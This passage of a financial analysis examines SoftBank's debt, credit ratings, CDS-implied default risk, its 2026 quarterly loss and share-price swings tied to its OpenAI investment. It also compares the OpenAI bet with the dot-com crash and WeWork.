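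When SoftBank calculates its LTV, it also subtracts asset-backed financing, such as margin loans, from both its debt and its holdings, according to its Japanese-language annual report (SoftBank Group, 2026). If half of the invented company's debt of 20 were a margin loan, this method would give it net debt of 10 and holdings of 90. Its LTV would be 11.1% instead of 20%, though it would owe the same amount. Excluding the loan is reasonable when it is non-recourse, meaning that the lender can claim only the pledged shares. But the method also lets SoftBank lower its LTV by changing the type of debt it has, and Goto lists non-recourse financing among the ways to get back under 25%.

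SoftBank counts only half the value of its hybrid bonds as debt because they have some features of shares. When an analyst asked why, since the bonds are still debt, Goto replied that the rating agencies do the same.

### What the rating agencies think

S&P rates SoftBank BB+, the highest junk rating. On 3 March 2026, after SoftBank agreed to invest another $30 billion in OpenAI, S&P changed its outlook from stable to negative, a warning that it might lower the rating. Bloomberg's *SoftBank Group CDS Rises to Near Year-High on S&P Outlook Cut* (2026) attributes the change to the risk that SoftBank might take longer than expected to restore the quality of its portfolio and the share that is easy to sell. On 16 July, S&P moved the outlook back to stable and kept the BB+ rating, according to Eastmoney's *标普将软银集团的评级展望从“负面”调整为“稳定” 维持BB+信用评级* (2026), so criticism that cites only the negative outlook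 is out of date.

S&P calculates LTV differently from SoftBank. Wallstreetcn's *S&P downgrades SoftBank's rating to negative* (2026) lists an LTV below 35% among S&P's conditions for improving its view of SoftBank. The ratio was already about half that by SoftBank's own measure, so S&P's figure must be much higher, probably because S&P counts debt that SoftBank leaves out. The two 35% thresholds are therefore not comparable.

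Japan Credit Rating Agency (JCR) is more favourable. It rates SoftBank A, five steps above BB+, though with a negative outlook. In *SoftBank Group Announces Follow-on Investment in OpenAI* (2026), JCR saw no immediate need to change the rating, partly because SoftBank had promised to stick to its limits on debt and cash. But it warned that a growing share of unlisted AI companies in SoftBank's portfolio could make net asset value more volatile, and that OpenAI had yet to show it could keep increasing revenue despite heavy costs.

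Moody's still rates SoftBank, although SoftBank stopped asking it for ratings in March 2020 and has given it no information since. After Moody's completed another review in August 2026, SoftBank Group accused it of relying on "subjective assumptions and hypotheses" and mentioned possible legal action in *Comment on Moody's Release Related to Unsolicited Ratings* (2026). The statement alleges factual errors but doesn't identify any.

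SoftBank is right that Moody's works without access to its management, but SoftBank chose to withhold that access, and Moody's has not always been negative about the company. In September 2025 it raised SoftBank to Ba2, one step below S&P's rating, citing lower debt and better financial management, according to Investing.com's *SoftBank Group upgraded to Ba2 by Moody's, outlook stable* (2025). Moody's put SoftBank's debt at about 23% of its assets' market value in June 2025. SoftBank's own LTV figure for the same date was 17.0%, according to Quartr's *SoftBank Group (9984) Q1 2026 earnings summary* (2025).

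### Whether SoftBank can carry the debt

Richard Kaye, a portfolio manager at the investment firm Comgest, told CNBC in June 2026 that SoftBank's debt is sustainable. According to 赵's summary of his argument, SoftBank owes less than 25% of the value of shares it could sell immediately, lenders still accept those shares as collateral, and SoftBank has enough other assets to absorb a one-time writedown if OpenAI disappointed. Richard Windsor, founder of the research firm Radio Free Mobile, told CNBC that SoftBank would very probably face a liquidity crisis if OpenAI fell short. A company in a liquidity crisis can't raise cash in time to pay its bills, even if its assets are worth more than its debts.

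Kaye is probably right that SoftBank's assets comfortably exceed its debts. Even the hypothetical company with a worthless OpenAI stake has assets worth three and a half times its debt. But he overstates how easily SoftBank could sell its assets, since OpenAI is not publicly traded.

His claim that a disappointment would end with a write-down is weaker, because two months after he spoke, SoftBank took out the loan that can require it to pay cash when OpenAI's shares fall. SoftBank could have repaid that $10 billion, about ¥1.6 trillion, from the cash it held in June. The pressure would be much greater if Arm's shares fell at the same time, because SoftBank has a separate $20 billion margin loan backed by its Arm shares.

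SoftBank promises to hold enough cash to redeem two years' worth of bonds. In June, it had ¥2.3 trillion against ¥1.5 trillion of bonds due. But the rule doesn't cover bank loans, and in September SoftBank still owed about ¥4.0 trillion on the bridge loan alone, so it depended on banks being willing to lend again.

They were willing, and offered more than SoftBank had asked for, which supports Kaye's view for now. The crisis Windsor describes would probably require OpenAI and Arm to fall in value at the same time, while banks were refusing new loans. That is possible, but much less certain than he suggests.

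### The loss for July to September 2026

SoftBank lost ¥1.115 trillion (about $7 billion) in the three months to September, though analysts had expected a small profit. It was the company's first quarterly loss in nearly two years, according to Morningstar's *SoftBank Group Shares Fall After Surprise Quarterly Loss* (2026). The loss outweighed the previous quarter's profit and left SoftBank with a net loss of ¥768 billion for the half-year, according to *(Update) SoftBank Group Logs 768-B.-Yen Net Loss for April-Sept* (2026). In the same six months a year earlier, when OpenAI's valuation was rising, SoftBank made ¥2.92 trillion.

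SoftBank took a $3.7 billion charge, equal to about half of the quarter's loss, after changing its plans to buy power-generation equipment for American data centres. Goto said the company had rushed to secure scarce equipment in a young industry and now needed to reassess whether it had bought the right things. The Wall Street Journal reported that SoftBank had reserved far more turbines than it could use. Both accounts could be true, and SoftBank's earnings report did not show how much of the charge was due to over-ordering. Falls in the value of other investments, including the online retailer Coupang, added to the loss.

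OpenAI did not cause the loss, because SoftBank did not change the price at which it values its OpenAI shares. At that price, the shares have been worth about $110 billion since the October payment. Cutting the price by 10% would cost SoftBank about $11 billion before tax, more than it lost in the whole September quarter.

In August, Goto suggested that SoftBank's low LTV might be a reason to invest more. He sounded more cautious in November, saying it was not the time to invest aggressively with share prices down and borrowing more expensive.

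## Share-price swings and the comparison with the dot-com crash and WeWork

SoftBank revalues its OpenAI shares once a quarter, but its own share price changes every trading day. Critics treat its falling share price and the rising cost of insuring its debt as signs that investors are losing faith in the OpenAI investment. They also point out that Son has lost enormous sums twice before, in the dot-com crash and on WeWork.

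### The share price since 2025

SoftBank's shares rose 92% in 2025, according to Morningstar, but not steadily. They set a record that September, after Oracle disclosed almost half a trillion dollars of future contracts, many of them with OpenAI. By early December they had fallen about 40% from their mid-October level, which McIntyre, in *SoftBank’s 40% Slide Raises New Questions About the AI Capital Cycle*, linked to unease about how much SoftBank was borrowing for AI. (SoftBank split each share into four at the start of 2026, so divide any older price in yen by four before comparing it with a newer one.)

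The shares then recovered quickly, helped by hopes that OpenAI would soon go public. On 1 June 2026 they jumped more than 14% to a record close. That made SoftBank Japan's most valuable listed company at ¥48.8 trillion, overtaking Toyota, which had led since 2003, according to Xinhua's *SoftBank overtakes Toyota as Japan's most valuable company*. Three days later SoftBank's shares fell more than 11% without an obvious trigger. On 26 June they dropped 13% after reports that OpenAI might delay its listing until 2027, according to IANS's *SoftBank stock plunges 13 pc on reports of possible OpenAI IPO delay* (2026).

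Some of the later swings had little to do with OpenAI's business. The shares fell by as much as 13% on 14 September, when AI stocks sold off worldwide. Stanciuc connects this to weekend calls by the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI for the industry to slow the development of more capable models. On 10 November the shares closed nearly 14% higher, hours before SoftBank reported its large quarterly loss. *Japanese investor SoftBank Group sinks into losses as company's AI hopes falter* (Kageyama, 2026) gives no reason for the rise. The shares fell by up to 11% the next morning but stayed slightly above their level before the jump.

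Larger falls followed. On 20 November, the day after Anthropic's stock-market debut, SoftBank closed 14.5% lower at ¥3,025, its worst day since August 2024, according to International Business Times' *SoftBank Loses 14.5% In Worst Day Since 2024* (2026). Anthropic's shares had finished their first day above the offer price but well below their opening price. On 25 November SoftBank was down another 15% at ¥2,692, its lowest since July 2025. Morningstar's *SoftBank Group Shares Tumble to Lowest in Over a Year* (2026) mentions an overnight fall in Arm's shares as well as Anthropic's shaky start.

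On 4 December, the report that OpenAI's revenue had stalled helped push Japan's Nikkei index down 2.7%. News On Japan's *Nikkei Plunges Below 60,000 on Friday as AI Stocks Tumble* lists SoftBank among the biggest contributors to the fall. By then, SoftBank's shares were about 60% below their June peak.

### Why investors use SoftBank as a stand-in for OpenAI

Ordinary investors can't buy OpenAI's shares on an exchange, so many who want to bet on or against the company trade SoftBank's shares instead. Jay Ritter, an emeritus finance professor, told CNBC that buying SoftBank is to some extent a leveraged bet on OpenAI, according to 赵. Leverage means that debt magnifies shareholders' gains and losses. If a company has holdings worth 100 and owes 20, its shareholders' stake is worth 80. If the holdings fall 40%, to 60, the stake falls to 40, and shareholders lose half their money.

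SoftBank's shares are an imperfect stand-in for OpenAI, though. If a company has assets of 100, including 30 in OpenAI, and debt of 20, its shareholders lose 37.5% if OpenAI becomes worthless and nothing else changes. SoftBank's shares have fallen by much more than that since June, so investors must also have lowered their valuations of Arm and other holdings, or become less willing to pay full value for what SoftBank owns.

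SoftBank was worth about $301 billion at its record close on 1 June, so a 60% fall leaves about $120 billion. SoftBank records its OpenAI shares at about $110 billion. If that figure is right, investors are valuing everything else SoftBank owns, including most of Arm, at only about $10 billion more than its debts. They probably think OpenAI is worth less than SoftBank records. But holding companies often trade for less than their assets are worth, and this discount may have grown. A listing would give OpenAI a market price and help settle the matter, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, has ruled one out for 2026.

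Private investors may be more optimistic. 凤凰网's *软银信用风险创2009年以来新高，压垮它的是OpenAI* (2026) mentions rumours that OpenAI is seeking new money at a pre-money valuation of up to $1.4 trillion, nearly twice the valuation at which SoftBank invested in 2026. That figure is doubtful because OpenAI has reportedly had trouble raising even $20 billion.

None of this proves that AI is a bubble. A falling share price shows that investors have become less optimistic, but their earlier view may have been the correct one. The price has also reversed direction twice since McIntyre said in December 2025 that a 40% fall was "dotcom numbers". By early June the shares were up about 70% for the year, but they have since fallen below their level when he made the comment.

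### The cost of insuring SoftBank's debt

Shareholders care about how much SoftBank could gain, while lenders mostly care about whether it will pay them back. A credit default swap (CDS) works like insurance for lenders. The buyer pays a yearly fee, called the spread, and the seller covers the loss if the borrower defaults. At a spread of 585 basis points, insuring $10 million of SoftBank's debt costs $585,000 a year.

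SoftBank's five-year credit default swap (CDS) spread was about 355 basis points in March 2026. By 20 October it had reached 432, a four-year high, according to 황 (2026), in *[일본 특징주] 소프트뱅크 CDS 프리미엄 432bp…4년 만에 최고*. It passed 500 on 25 November, and Reuters put it at 534.6 the next day. By 5 December it was about 585, the highest since August 2009, according to 金融界's *软银AI豪赌告急！OpenAI失速引爆信用危机，软银CDS成本飙至2009年来最高* (2026).

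Taketoshi Tsuchiya, chief executive of Fujiwara Capital, attributes the increase partly to OpenAI's slower revenue growth and the possible delay to its listing. He also mentions the risk that Democratic gains in the US midterm elections could hold up data-centre construction.

Analysts can turn a spread into an implied chance of default. They first assume how much lenders would recover, usually 40%. The seller then loses 60 for every 100 insured if SoftBank defaults, and at 534.6 basis points collects about 5.35 a year. To break even, the yearly default rate has to be 5.35 ÷ 60, or about 8.9%. Compounding that continuously over five years gives:

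chance of default = 1 − e^(−5 × spread ÷ (1 − recovery)) = 1 − e^(−5 × 0.05346 ÷ 0.6) ≈ 36%

Reuters gave 34.8%, probably because it used slightly different assumptions.

| Date in 2026 | Spread (basis points) | Implied chance of default within five years |
|---|---|---|
| March | about 355 | 26% |
| 20 October | 432 | 30% |
| 26 November | 534.6 | 36% |
| 5 December | about 585 | 39% |

It would be a mistake to read the last row as "SoftBank has a 39% chance of going bust". The result depends heavily on the recovery assumption, which nobody can check in advance. At the same 585 points, it is 31% if lenders would recover a fifth of their money and 52% if they would recover three-fifths. (A higher recovery means a smaller loss per default, so defaults have to be more likely to justify the same fee.)

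Expected losses account for only part of the spread. Sellers of protection also charge extra because their losses would probably come when other AI investments were failing too. Demand for protection also affects the spread, since SoftBank had raised about $37 billion from bonds and loans in 2026 by mid-September and some of those lenders probably want insurance. Fewer than one in ten companies with a rating like SoftBank's BB+ from S&P have defaulted within five years. SoftBank's spread was also this high in 2009, and it did not default afterward.

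Bonds that SoftBank sold to Japanese individuals in September imply a much lower risk. On 4 December they yielded about 236 basis points more than Japanese government bonds, which the same formula converts to an 18% chance of default over five years. The comparison is loose because the bonds are in yen, run until 2033, and are held by individuals, who tend to keep them to maturity. Still, one market price implies twice the default risk of the other, so the two can hardly both be forecasts.

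The rise in the spread still matters because it affects what SoftBank pays to borrow. SoftBank may need to refinance its bank loan in 2028, and if worried lenders demand much higher interest by then, its debts will be harder to service.

### What happened after the dot-com crash

SoftBank's worst share-price fall began in February 2000. It had bought stakes in hundreds of internet companies, and when the dot-com bubble burst, its shares lost about 99% of their value in under three years. Son lost around $70 billion on paper. The shares took more than twenty years to return to their 2000 peak.

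One small investment from that period made up for much of the damage. In 2000 SoftBank put $20 million into Alibaba, then a new Chinese e-commerce company. Its stake was worth $58 billion when Alibaba went public in 2014, according to The Star. Son's defenders can fairly say that people who wrote him off in 2002 were badly wrong.

Alibaba is a poor guide to OpenAI, however, because SoftBank made about 2,900 times its $20 million investment. The same multiple on $64.6 billion would be $187 trillion, more than the world produces in a year. Even a tenfold gain on the shares it bought in 2026 would require OpenAI to be worth more than $7 trillion. SoftBank could also wait fourteen years for Alibaba because it had invested so little.

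Arm is a better precedent for a large bet. SoftBank bought the company for $32 billion in 2016 and listed it in 2023, as interest in AI was taking off. By September 2025 Arm made up about half the value of SoftBank's portfolio. Arm shows that Son can put tens of billions into one company and do very well, although SoftBank owned all of Arm and could decide for itself whether to list it.

The financing has some similarities with that of 2000, when telecom-equipment makers such as Lucent and Nortel lent customers money to buy their products, then took large losses after those customers failed. OpenAI has far more revenue than most dot-com companies ever had, which makes a complete collapse less likely. But SoftBank depends much more on a single company than it did then. Its interest-bearing debt, excluding its subsidiaries' borrowing, was already about ¥16.3 trillion ($104 billion) at the end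 of 2025.

### How close the WeWork comparison is

WeWork rented office space on long leases and sublet it to tenants who could leave at short notice. SoftBank and its first Vision Fund began investing in the company in 2017. WeWork's attempt to go public failed in 2019. SoftBank rescued the company, but it still filed for bankruptcy in 2023.

Ren puts the cost of WeWork to Son at $11.5 billion, and CNBC puts it at over $14 billion. The lower figure probably covers only the shares, and the higher one probably also includes loans and guarantees that SoftBank provided to keep WeWork going.

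In November 2019 Son admitted that his judgement had been poor and that he had ignored problems with WeWork's co-founder, Adam Neumann, especially over governance. The next year he said that investing in WeWork had been foolish.

| | WeWork | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in valuation | $21 billion to $45 billion in just over a year | $260 billion to $730 billion (pre-money) in eleven months |
| Revenue | About $1.8 billion in 2018 | About $50 billion a year |
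| Valuation divided by that revenue | 25 | 15 |
| Long-term commitments | Office leases | Computing contracts and data-centre leases |
| Less certain income | Tenants on short terms | Subscribers who can cancel |
| SoftBank's money | Lost $11.5 billion to over $14 billion | Invested $64.6 billion |
| SoftBank's influence | About a third of the shares by 2019, then control | About 13% |

Ren's best point is that OpenAI and WeWork both had fixed costs but uncertain income. They promised to pay for capacity years ahead without knowing whether customers would stay, so they needed investors to keep supplying cash. OpenAI's customers might be more loyal than WeWork's tenants, but its commitments are far larger.

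The comparison with WeWork is weaker on price. WeWork's valuation rose largely because SoftBank kept paying more, whereas other investors supplied about three-quarters of OpenAI's 2026 round. OpenAI also looks cheaper relative to its revenue, partly because its revenue has grown since SoftBank agreed the price. At the start of 2026, its annualised revenue was about $20 billion, which made the $730 billion valuation about 36 times revenue.

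Governance is harder to compare. Neumann's special voting shares gave him control of WeWork, and he had personally leased buildings to it. Nothing so blatant is known about Altman's dealings with SoftBank. But SoftBank was able to take over WeWork when the company got into trouble, which it couldn't do at OpenAI.

Another parallel with WeWork is Son's confidence in founders, whose personalities seem to influence him heavily. Tangermann cites a Bloomberg report from May 2026 in which SoftBank insiders worried that Son was star-struck by Altman. In November Son called his decision not to invest in Anthropic "one of my mistakes" and recalled thinking that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was "an incredible guy".

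SoftBank has also had much larger losses than WeWork. The Vision Funds lost almost $70 billion in the two years to March 2023, more than SoftBank has put into OpenAI, and SoftBank survived. Outside investors bore some of that loss, and SoftBank raised cash by selling Alibaba shares, whose value didn't depend on the same start-ups. Arm is the obvious asset to sell today, but its shares tend to fall when investors worry about AI.

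### Son's answer to talk of a bubble

Son rejects the dot-com crash as a useful warning. In June 2026 he said AI was "more than 10x, probably 50x bigger than dot-com", and later that month he made his remark about "blasphemy". In July he told executives in Tokyo that asking whether AI is a bubble is "a foolish question" (Ono, 2026, *Those who condemn AI are themselves spitting upward*). He compared the doubters to people who questioned cars and planes. He said that by 2040 AI-related industries would account for about 20% of the world's economic output, and that meeting demand would take almost $5 trillion of investment a year.

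OpenAI could still be a poor investment at $730 billion even if Son is right that AI will transform the economy, as he may well be. The internet became as important as its enthusiasts said it would in 2000, but most of the companies SoftBank had backed lost money for it. AI could also boom without OpenAI leading it. Anthropic's revenue passed OpenAI's for the first time in the second quarter of 2026, at $11.5 billion against $6.7 billion, according to 凤凰网. OpenAI objects to such comparisons because Anthropic counts sales made through cloud partners and OpenAI doesn't.

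Son accepts that a crash could happen. He said in June that electronics and carmaking "crashed in 1929" but then grew for the next hundred years, so a correction would be "the best investment opportunity to me". However, the Dow Jones index of American shares did not regain its 1929 peak until 1954. SoftBank would find it harder than a debt-free investor to wait 25 years, because it has large debts due by 2028.

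SoftBank may also lack the money to buy after a crash. In June, Son had described falling share prices and wider credit spreads as his best opportunity, but the same conditions made Goto cautious in November.
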